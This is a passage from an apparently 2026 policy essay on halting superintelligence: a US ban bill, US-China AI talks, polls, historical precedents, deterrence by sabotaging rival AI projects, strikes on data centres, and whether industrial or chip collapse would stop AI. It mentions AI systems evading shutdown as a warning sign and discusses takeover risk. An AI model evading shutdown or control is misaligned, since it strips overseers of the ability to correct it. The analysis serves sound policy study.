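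These decisions show that a leading company will sometimes interrupt valuable work for safety. But each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and its competitors could carry on. The companies were also repairing failures that had already embarrassed them, and a few weeks of repairs was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the race for years. OpenAI's August pauses ended without any agreement about what a safe superintelligence would require.

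### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version the next day. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could regulate it.

Accounts of the bill differ on what counts as superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill covers AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. Under the narrower definition, a system that only matched people at most work might escape the ban. Both accounts also include AI that could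 disempower humanity, whatever its other abilities.

The bill would also prohibit systems that show certain warning signs. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and recursive self-improvement. Depending largely on how officials interpreted it, the ban on recursive self-improvement might apply to systems already in use, given METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

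The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the department would adjust every year. That is ten times the limit in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so a developer could still train another DeepSeek-V3. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or release new ones, until the department was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. The president would appoint the department's head, so a president who disliked the department could accidentally prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. The pause could also end early if a president who opposed it filled the posts quickly and approved weak rules.

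Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could people acting outside any company, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its permission to operate and forfeit its assets, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". People can tell from the numerical threshold what is illegal, but the warning signs are vaguer, which is a serious defect in a law with long prison sentences.

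Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders introduced the bill, so it had little chance of passing. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, said a pause and a ban should top the party's agenda from day one. She has no committee leadership post, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. One user, who claimed to have terminal lung cancer, replied asking her to reconsider because AI research might save his life.

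The election improved the bill's chances of a hearing more than its chances of becoming law. Both versions were still in committee in early November. If they do not pass before the new Congress meets in January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto the bill if it passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans.

But Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out making companies get a licence before they release a new model. On 29 September he and six technology executives signed a White House accord under which companies would set up internal controls and a board committee, and appoint an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It might make some accidents less likely, but a company could comply fully and still build superintelligence as fast as possible.

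### What the United States and China have agreed

Sanders accepts that a ban in one country would not be enough. He compares the task to Ronald Reagan's negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev, which led to a 1987 treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles. The treaty shows that bitter rivals can agree to inspections. But both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither could have gained much by hiding a few missiles, whereas a single hidden AI project might give whoever ran it a decisive advantage.

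The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI mainly as a source of accidents and military danger. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) describes a first agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, which China's foreign ministry confirmed (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). The Next Web reported that their May 2026 summit in Beijing produced no schedule, working group or signed text on AI.

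*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the first dialogue took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. When Xi visited the White House that month, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (*'Under human control'*, The Business Times, 2026). They still agreed to hold further talks and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

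Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned them to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later, the US government tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips abroad that Chinese companies could rent remotely, and China objected.

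Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said it was good to have safeguards, "at least on a minimal basis", but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day he announced "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, though Trump gave no details or timetable.

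Bessent was more specific, saying the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA did not find this understanding in any written statement released after the talks. It quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. The leaders also signed a declaration with Vladimir Putin. Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) lists four points, on the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, none of which mentions AI.

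China has not accepted a slowdown either. According to the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. A country can want both and still develop AI as fast as possible.

The two governments have announced no limits on the size of a training run, the number of chips or the use of AI to improve AI. The talks could still help with the assurance problem, because officials who already exchange warnings will find it easier to negotiate about other issues. A China specialist in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) is less hopeful. She says Beijing used talks under Biden mainly to gather information about the United States, and often sent diplomats who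 knew little about the technology. She would take the presence of Chinese technical experts as a sign that the talks had become serious.

The American lead makes a halt especially hard to negotiate. A halt that also froze the supply of chips would keep China behind for as long as it lasted, but if China could keep building its own chips, the United States would fear losing its lead. Bessent says American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage. Beijing has little reason to accept that permanently, so a treaty might have to offer China a share of the benefits from AI that remained legal.

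Other governments have asked for more. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed both on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, but wanted governments to also halt work on recursive self-improvement. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Most of the 22 countries have no frontier developer to restrain, so they give up little by supporting human control.

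### What the public wants

Polls show broad support for caution in the United States, but the figures depend on the question. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that 64% of American adults thought developers should not build superhuman AI until someone had shown it to be safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superintelligence after enough testing, so it is better evidence of support for a moratorium than for a permanent ban. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and most respondents had probably thought little about how to enforce one.

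In a 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 51% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it, with most of the rest neutral. YouGov had earlier found support of 58% to 61% using several other wordings. Neither organisation asked people to choose between a halt and a specific loss, such as slower medical progress or a Chinese lead in AI.

Voters may also oppose AI companies for reasons unrelated to extinction. In a recent poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Many objections to data centres concern electricity bills and noise. This opposition could still slow AI, and Sanders wants a national moratorium on new data centres as well as a ban on superintelligence. But quieter data centres that didn't raise electricity bills would satisfy many of these voters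 without reducing the risk of extinction.

### Have people held back a technology before?

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The American government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not occur.

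This worked because the field was small and most of its members worked in universities that depended on public grants. Few had investors to answer to, and waiting delayed their work by months. They could also reduce the danger by using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. AI has a similarly small group of leading researchers, some of whom have warned of the danger themselves. But most of them work for companies with enormous investments to recover, and the researchers have no reliable way to weaken a superintelligence before studying it. The Asilomar rules also did not bind everyone, and the secret Soviet weapons programme later used genetic engineering.

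Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and many countries soon banned using the same technique to produce a baby. The UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Even so, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty is not the only reason for the restraint.

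Cloning a person is dangerous, repels most people and offers little that existing fertility treatments do not. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts. No country expects to become richer or win a war by cloning its citizens. All of this makes cloning easier to ban than AI, although public disgust at AI could grow if people came to see superintelligence as a threat to their children. The consequences of a violation also differ. The scientist He Jiankui defied a similar norm by editing the genes of twin girls, which he announced in 2018. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and the norm survived. The first violation of a norm against superintelligence might end the norm, and might also kill everyone.

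The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging case because it restrained a profitable industry. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosols, but they damaged the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty, and production fell almost to zero. A few companies made most CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, and they could profit from selling substitutes. Rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. The evidence was also unusually clear, since British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

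Scientists could even detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery. AI research leaves no trace in the atmosphere. Governments also have no measurement of extinction risk as persuasive as the ozone hole, and existing AI could provide only some of the benefits developers hope to gain from superintelligence.

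Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips and the machines that print them, just as only a few made CFCs. The Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join. An AI treaty could deny chips to outsiders in the same way. That would put heavy pressure on a country without its own chip industry, but much less on China if it learned to make everything it needed. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Trump says that if the United States won't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves".

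## Could states force a halt on a country that refuses?

If a country refused to join a halt, the governments that had agreed to it would presumably try diplomacy first, then sanctions and a refusal to sell it chips, and military force only if everything else failed. This might work against a small country that buys its chips abroad. It is much less likely to work against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and would have to apply most of the pressure on any other country.

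### Sanctions and chips

The United Nations Security Council can order every member state to impose sanctions, even on a country that has rejected the relevant treaty. It has done so against North Korea since 2006, and North Korea still has nuclear weapons. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied 204 uses of sanctions and judged about a third of them at least partly successful. The rate was about half when the demand was modest and 30% when it was a major change of policy. These figures may be too high, since the political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of the 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition. A government that thinks superintelligence will decide who dominates the world would see giving it up as a major change of policy.

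Sanctions may also be too slow, since a country that already held 10,000 H100s might need only about four months to complete a frontier-sized training run. Refusing to sell it more chips would mainly limit later projects.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to control advanced chips as they control enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, and officials would visit to check that the chips were still there. But they intend these controls for terrorists and small hostile states, and rely on threats to deter the great powers.

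### The 2023 TIME article

The best-known proposal to use force is in a TIME article by Yudkowsky (2023), *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wrote that other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear war, and to put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange.

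The proposal was for states to enforce a ban once one existed. It did not call for attacks on data centres operating at the time, or for private violence, which Yudkowsky has since opposed at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also keeps force as a last resort.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that Eliezer Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. He was asking governments to risk nuclear war to avoid a catastrophe from AI, though the headline makes it sound as though he wanted a war. The nuclear war is also hypothetical, so the complaint is weak without some estimate of both risks.

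A member of the Effective Altruism Forum raised a more serious objection in a discussion of the article, pointing out that bombing a country that never signed a treaty does not enforce the treaty. Another member replied that a country openly building biological weapons would face retaliation even if it had not joined the convention against them, and that most small countries would probably give in before anyone used force.

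International law mostly prevents states from using a treaty or military force to impose a halt on a country that refuses. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a country that has not consented to it, and a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force is void. The UN Charter forbids force between states except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Training an AI model is not an armed attack as anyone now understands the term. Some lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but a data centre that might produce something uncontrollable next year would be hard to fit within even that exception. The Security Council could lawfully authorise a strike on a small holdout, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto a strike on themselves.

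### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because each side would suspect the other of working in secret, so they propose deterrence instead.

Suppose one country races towards superintelligence. Everyone may die if it loses control of the system, and if it keeps control, it may gain weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear forces and leave them at its mercy. Its rivals lose either way, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage the project before it finishes. That prospect should deter any country from trying. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. They believe it already exists by default and want governments to make it more stable.

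Under MAIM, states would threaten to make the project fail, which strategists call *deterrence by denial*, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. The sabotage would start covertly and become more open and destructive if the project continued, with military strikes among the most extreme steps.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement, as the trigger. The threat can work only if rivals can see this coming, stop it in time and keep the retaliation limited.

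### Could rivals see it coming?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies would mostly count chips and data centres, and so could miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come in sudden jumps and at many sites. Better spying would help, but the spying state could also steal methods and speed up its own work.

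MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that there may be no clear moment to act, because each new model does slightly more of the research than the last. Anthropic's later experience supports this. The company was unsure whether its newest released model had met the company's threshold for AI-driven acceleration, and a foreign intelligence agency would have had less information.

Mistakes would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. Suppose an intelligence agency would notice 80% of the time when the rival was close, and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time when it wasn't. About seven in ten alarms would then be false, because the rival wouldn't be close in most years.

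Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals, for example, have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't defined "devastating", yet no rival seems willing to test the threshold. This analogy is weaker than it looks, because a country knows when its power grid has failed, but a government trying to detect an intelligence recursion may not know whether anything has happened.

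Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade countries to accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see it.

### Could they stop it in time?

David Abecassis, one of the four researchers behind the draft treaty, thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years. Neither side can know, but even a few months is little time for a government to confirm what is happening, agree on a response and carry it out.

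Sabotage might not stop a project. MIRI expects developers to notice the damage and resume from an earlier version. It cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about AI, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down but neither stopped, though MIRI admits the sample is small.

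Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, see a deeper flaw. A country loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is sabotaged, so carrying on may look better if there is any chance that the programme would survive. Hendrycks and colleagues strengthen this objection to their own argument when they warn that officials afraid of losing the race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of their AI. Officials willing to risk human survival are unlikely to be deterred by the prospect of a delay.

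Hendrycks and Khoja answer that imperfect deterrence can still be useful. A determined country would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less dangerous methods if rivals tied their threats to the worst ones. If it ignored every warning, its intentions would at least be clear. These benefits are real, but they would only slow the country down. To threaten something worse than delay, rivals would have to target things unrelated to AI, which would bring back the threat of punishment that MAIM was meant to avoid.

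### Would retaliation stay limited?

As precautions, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments tell one another in advance which acts would bring which response, put large data centres far from cities, distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, and agree not to fortify their sites. The last proposal follows the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that neither could feel safe enough to strike first.

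In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that a conflict could stay confined to AI after a missile attack on many data centres, and thinks the attack would probably lead to full-scale war. He also doubts that countries would believe the threat, because each must be convinced that its rivals take superintelligence seriously and would risk war over it. Past cases suggest that rivals might not take that risk. American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did, and North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop its own.

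Countries will race if nobody believes the threat, but if everyone believes it, a government that thinks it is about to be attacked has a reason to attack first, as AI Frontiers warns. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race creates this danger and that their rules would reduce it. They also reject RAND's description of the threats as "unilateral and coercive", since they regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression. They may be right about who would be to blame, but that would not limit any war that followed.

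Two other RAND proposals try to make the race less frightening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would make the AI industry more resilient, partly to avoid disrupting American progress. Both might reduce the chance of war between the United States and China. But a country can withstand a rival's lead only if the AI stays under somebody's control, and an AI industry that is hard to disrupt would also be hard to halt by force.

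### What happened after strikes on nuclear sites

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, but no war followed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has studied Iraqi sources, argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had not firmly decided to build one. After the strike, Saddam Hussein committed himself to a secret weapons programme with far more staff and money. Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq still had no bomb when inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991. The strike may have closed one route to a weapon while leading Iraq to put much more effort into another.

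The results were better in Syria, where Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in September 2007. Syria did not retaliate and apparently never rebuilt it. Israel did not publicly admit responsibility until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government to hold back from retaliating. Syria had also relied on North Korean help and had little capacity to rebuild alone.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Donald Trump said the main enrichment sites had been "obliterated". American military intelligence estimated in a leaked early assessment that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Before the attack,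 the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. After the attack, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was.

Iran's immediate retaliation against the United States was limited to a missile attack on an American base in Qatar, which it warned of in advance, and a ceasefire followed within days. But the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, so nobody will find out how long Iran would have needed to recover from the first strikes.

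None of these countries had nuclear weapons, so they are poor guides to what China or the United States would do. They are better evidence of how much strikes delay a program. The strikes destroyed buildings and equipment, but the knowledge survived, and in Iraq and Iran outsiders could see less of the program afterwards than before. Strikes would probably work less well against AI, because a trained model can be copied to many places, unlike enriched uranium, which is heavy and hard to replace.

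### When would force lower the total danger?

One participant in the forum discussion of Yudkowsky's article thought his plan made sense if AI was more than 99% likely to kill everyone, but was "absolutely insane" if the risk was below 20%. Another thought even a 15% risk would be far more frightening than nuclear war. Whether a strike makes sense also depends on how much of the risk it would remove.

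Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine as smoke blocked sunlight. Other scientists dispute how much smoke there would be, and a war with China might be smaller. Taking five billion as the cost, and counting only people alive today, a strike lowers expected deaths if

risk of extinction × share of it removed × 8 billion > added chance of nuclear war × 5 billion

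The table shows the highest added chance of nuclear war at which a strike would still save lives on balance.

| Risk of extinction from the project | Strike removes 5% of the risk | Strike removes 25% | Strike removes 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.16% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 4% | 12% |
| 50% | 4% | 20% | 60% |
| 95% | 7.6% | 38% | Any |

For someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, force can be worth a large risk of nuclear war if it works. But if a strike only delays a project by a few months, the limits in the left-hand column are probably closer to the truth, and the risk from striking a nuclear power could easily exceed them. False alarms lower the limits further. If only three alarms in ten are genuine, the 4% in the middle of the second row falls to 1.2%.

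The impersonal view is more favourable to force, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and extinction would not. But those survivors could build AI again, perhaps with weaker institutions. A strike would also increase the risk from AI if the country responded as Iraq did, by moving its research into hiding, spending more on it and ending talks with inspectors.

MIRI wants states to act much earlier, against the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because these are easier to detect than automated research and leave more time to respond. But governments would have to threaten war over chips long before anyone could prove the chips were dangerous, when such a threat is hardest to believe.

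The case for force is strongest against a small country without nuclear weapons, after the United States and China have both joined a halt and cut off its supply of chips. The country could not easily replace what a strike destroyed, the Security Council could authorise the strike, and no great power would be likely to defend it. Even then, governments would need good evidence that the country's AI project was dangerous and a plan for using the time they gained. If the United States or China refused to halt, other countries could still bargain with it, but trying to force it to stop would risk a nuclear war that might well kill more people than a strike could be expected to save.

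## Would an industrial collapse stop AI research?

If governments will not agree on a halt and cannot force one on each other, an industrial collapse may look like the only thing that would stop AI research. The idea has some basis, because AI research depends on industry more than most research does. Training a frontier model takes chips that only a few factories can make, in hundreds of steps over about three months, using machines with more than 100,000 parts. It also takes a lot of electricity. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 58,000 American homes.

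The chips also need constant maintenance. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. Without technicians, spare parts and steady power, a training run of that size would soon stop for good.

A lasting, worldwide collapse of manufacturing, power and transport would end frontier research. It would stop secret projects as well as declared ones, without a treaty or inspectors. But most of the world's eight billion people depend on the same industry for food, and survivors who rebuilt it could resume AI research.

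### Kaczynski's case for collapse

Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people, wrote *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016) in prison to explain why he thought industrial civilisation had to end. The book is about technology in general, but in 1995 he had predicted that intelligent machines would either wipe people out or leave nearly all of them living like domestic animals.

Kaczynski's argument in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011) concerns self-propagating systems, which he defined as systems that tend to promote their own survival and propagation. Living things are one example, and he extended the idea to human groups. He argued that competition rewards groups that take short-term advantages, so a group that spends money preparing for rare disasters loses to one that doesn't. Fast transport and communication leave a few enormous groups competing worldwide. The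 world economy is also so complex and closely connected that a breakdown in one place can spread everywhere.

Kaczynski concluded that this competition would eventually destroy the conditions that complex life needs. He thought the same process might explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. He wanted collapse to come early because he believed nobody would survive a late one.

In *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory*, the economist Robin Hanson disputes the claim about competition. He says most large organisations spend a lot preparing for rare disasters. He also says that world output has never even halved, while a total collapse would require at least thirty halvings. Researchers could test the theory on small competing systems, but he knows of no test that supports it. He adds that anyone who believed the theory should prefer to divide the world into a dozen mostly isolated regions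 rather than destroy civilisation.

These are good reasons to doubt that collapse is inevitable. But the point about halvings is less reassuring than it seems, because industry could fail long before output reached zero, and a 90% fall takes little more than three halvings. Past growth is also weak evidence about a danger that did not exist before.

In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019) finds a deeper problem in Kaczynski's values, arguing that Kaczynski counts the harms of technology but ignores nearly all its benefits, including a life expectancy that has more than doubled since the late 18th century. Kaczynski concedes that people without modern technology are powerless against disease, but says they can accept it "stoically". Moen asks why people in industrial societies could not be equally stoical about their own troubles. Kaczynski answers that nobody is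 to blame for natural harms, whereas other people impose the harms of technology. That difference may matter for assigning blame, but dying of an infection is no less bad when nobody is to blame for it.

Kaczynski also assumes that technology can lead only to extinction or to a comfortable captivity, although he insists elsewhere that no society can predict its own development for long. If he is right about prediction, he can't know that these are the only possible futures, or that a collapse would produce the small, free communities he wanted.

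Kaczynski's plan also has a practical flaw. He argues that moderation fails because groups that limit their use of technology lose to groups that don't. By the same reasoning, Moen says, any country that kept its industry while others lost theirs would gain an advantage. To prevent rebuilding, revolutionaries would also have to destroy scientific knowledge everywhere and imprison, brainwash or kill the people who had it. Moen takes Kaczynski's worries about uncontrolled technology seriously, but thinks research on the dangers and stronger international institutions are far more promising responses.

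### Why a partial collapse would not be enough

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter reached a similar conclusion about countries that simplify alone. Butterick's *The collapse of complex societies* summarises Tainter's 1988 book of the same name, in which Tainter argues that societies deal with problems by becoming more complex, for instance by adding officials, specialists and infrastructure. Each addition takes more resources and achieves less than the last. Eventually the society uses so much of its resources to maintain itself that it collapses after a war or natural disaster it could once have survived.

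A country could try to avoid collapse by deliberately shrinking its economy, but Tainter calls this politically irrational because he thinks it would invite domination by another country. He expects the next collapse to be global, since every modern state has rivals that are also complex societies. If he is right, one country's industrial failure would not end the AI race, because its competitors would carry on and might hire its researchers and buy its chips.

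Even a very destructive war might leave enough industry for AI research to continue. *Global industrial disruption following nuclear war* estimates that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure and, through broken supply chains, reduce industrial output by 25%. The loss could be larger, because some effects of such a war are poorly understood. But if three-quarters of output survived, some countries could probably still run large data centres, even while billions of people went hungry.

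A collapse might also come too late to prevent an AI takeover, which some people fear will happen in the next few years. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 computer study, modelled population, industry, pollution, food and natural resources. According to Butterick, its projection based on the trends of the time showed population falling rapidly only after about 2050. Fear of collapse might even increase the demand for AI. Tainter thought only a new, more abundant source of energy could postpone a global collapse, and Butterick hints that people may hope software will invent one.

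### A financial crash

When people predict that AI will collapse, they often mean that investors will lose their money. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the American Nasdaq share index fell by 78% and many internet companies failed, but the cables stayed in the ground and more people went online. Similarly, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987 and funding became scarce, yet two years later Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs had a neural network that could read handwritten digits.

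A crash would mostly slow the purchase of new chips. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, one common estimate, developers can do about seven times as much with their computing power every year. Suppose a crash kept the stock of chips level for three years and methods improved at half their usual pace. Measured in doublings, developers would make about 28% of their normal progress over that time, so the crash would set them back roughly two years.

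If AI companies went bankrupt, their creditors would sell their chips, probably to the richest surviving companies or to governments. A two-year delay in AI progress could be valuable if safety research continued, but companies short of money might cut that research first because it earns them little. A crash could also make the public lose interest in regulating AI shortly before progress resumed.

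### A stop in chip production

A war or natural disaster could stop the production of advanced chips while leaving most of the economy intact. Most of the supply depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which nobody could replace quickly. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024, with its own experts and all its usual suppliers available. Rebuilding without those experts and suppliers would take longer.

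In the meantime, existing chips would wear out. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* estimates from Meta's experience that about 9% of H100s would fail each year. Over 54 days, faulty chips caused 148 interruptions and faults in their memory caused another 72. Together these affected about 1.3% of the chips, equivalent to about 9% a year.

Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart. Counting only the 148 chip faults would give 6% a year, and the rate of permanent failure could be even lower. But chips probably fail more often as they age. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives one failure per 50,000 hours of use, or about 18% a year, although this seems to count every kind of interruption. An unnamed Google engineer quoted by Tom's Hardware expected heavily used chips to last only one to three years.

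The table shows what would remain at different rates of loss. The last column shows how much the efficiency of methods would have to rise each year to make up for the loss.

| Chips lost each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Yearly gain in efficiency needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 73% | 54% | 6% |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 10% |
| 18% | 37% | 14% | 22% |
| 33% | 13% | 2% | 50% |

If efficiency triples each year, it rises by 200%, far more than any row requires. If a shortage of chips for experiments slowed progress to a third of its usual pace, so that tripling took three years, efficiency would still rise by about 44% a year, enough for every row except the last. Better methods could therefore more than make up for worn-out chips, though this is less certain if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable methods help mainly in very large training runs.

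Owners could also make their chips last longer by running them less intensively and taking parts from broken machines. At a 9% yearly loss, a company that began with 100,000 H100s would have about 39,000 after ten years. Under the optimistic assumptions used earlier for a project with 10,000 chips, the company could still complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month.

The loss of growth in computing power would slow AI much more than the wearing out of existing chips would. At 2.3-fold a year, the world's computing power would normally grow 64-fold in five years. Without new chips, it would fall to 62% of its starting level, leaving developers with about a hundredth of what they would otherwise have had. If methods kept improving at full speed, overall progress, measured in doublings, would continue at about half its normal rate. If methods improved a third as fast, progress would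 fall to about a seventh of its normal rate. A five-year stop in chip production would therefore delay AI by two and a half to four and a half years, assuming that growth afterwards returned to its old rate.

A collapse in chip production might help people who wanted a halt, because inspectors would have a shrinking stock of chips to track. But governments would probably decide who could use the remaining chips, and after a war they might reserve them for their armed forces. AI research would then move into classified laboratories, where inspectors would find it hardest to monitor. If the United States and China had just fought over Taiwan, they would also be less likely to trust each other.

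### What a general collapse would do to the food supply

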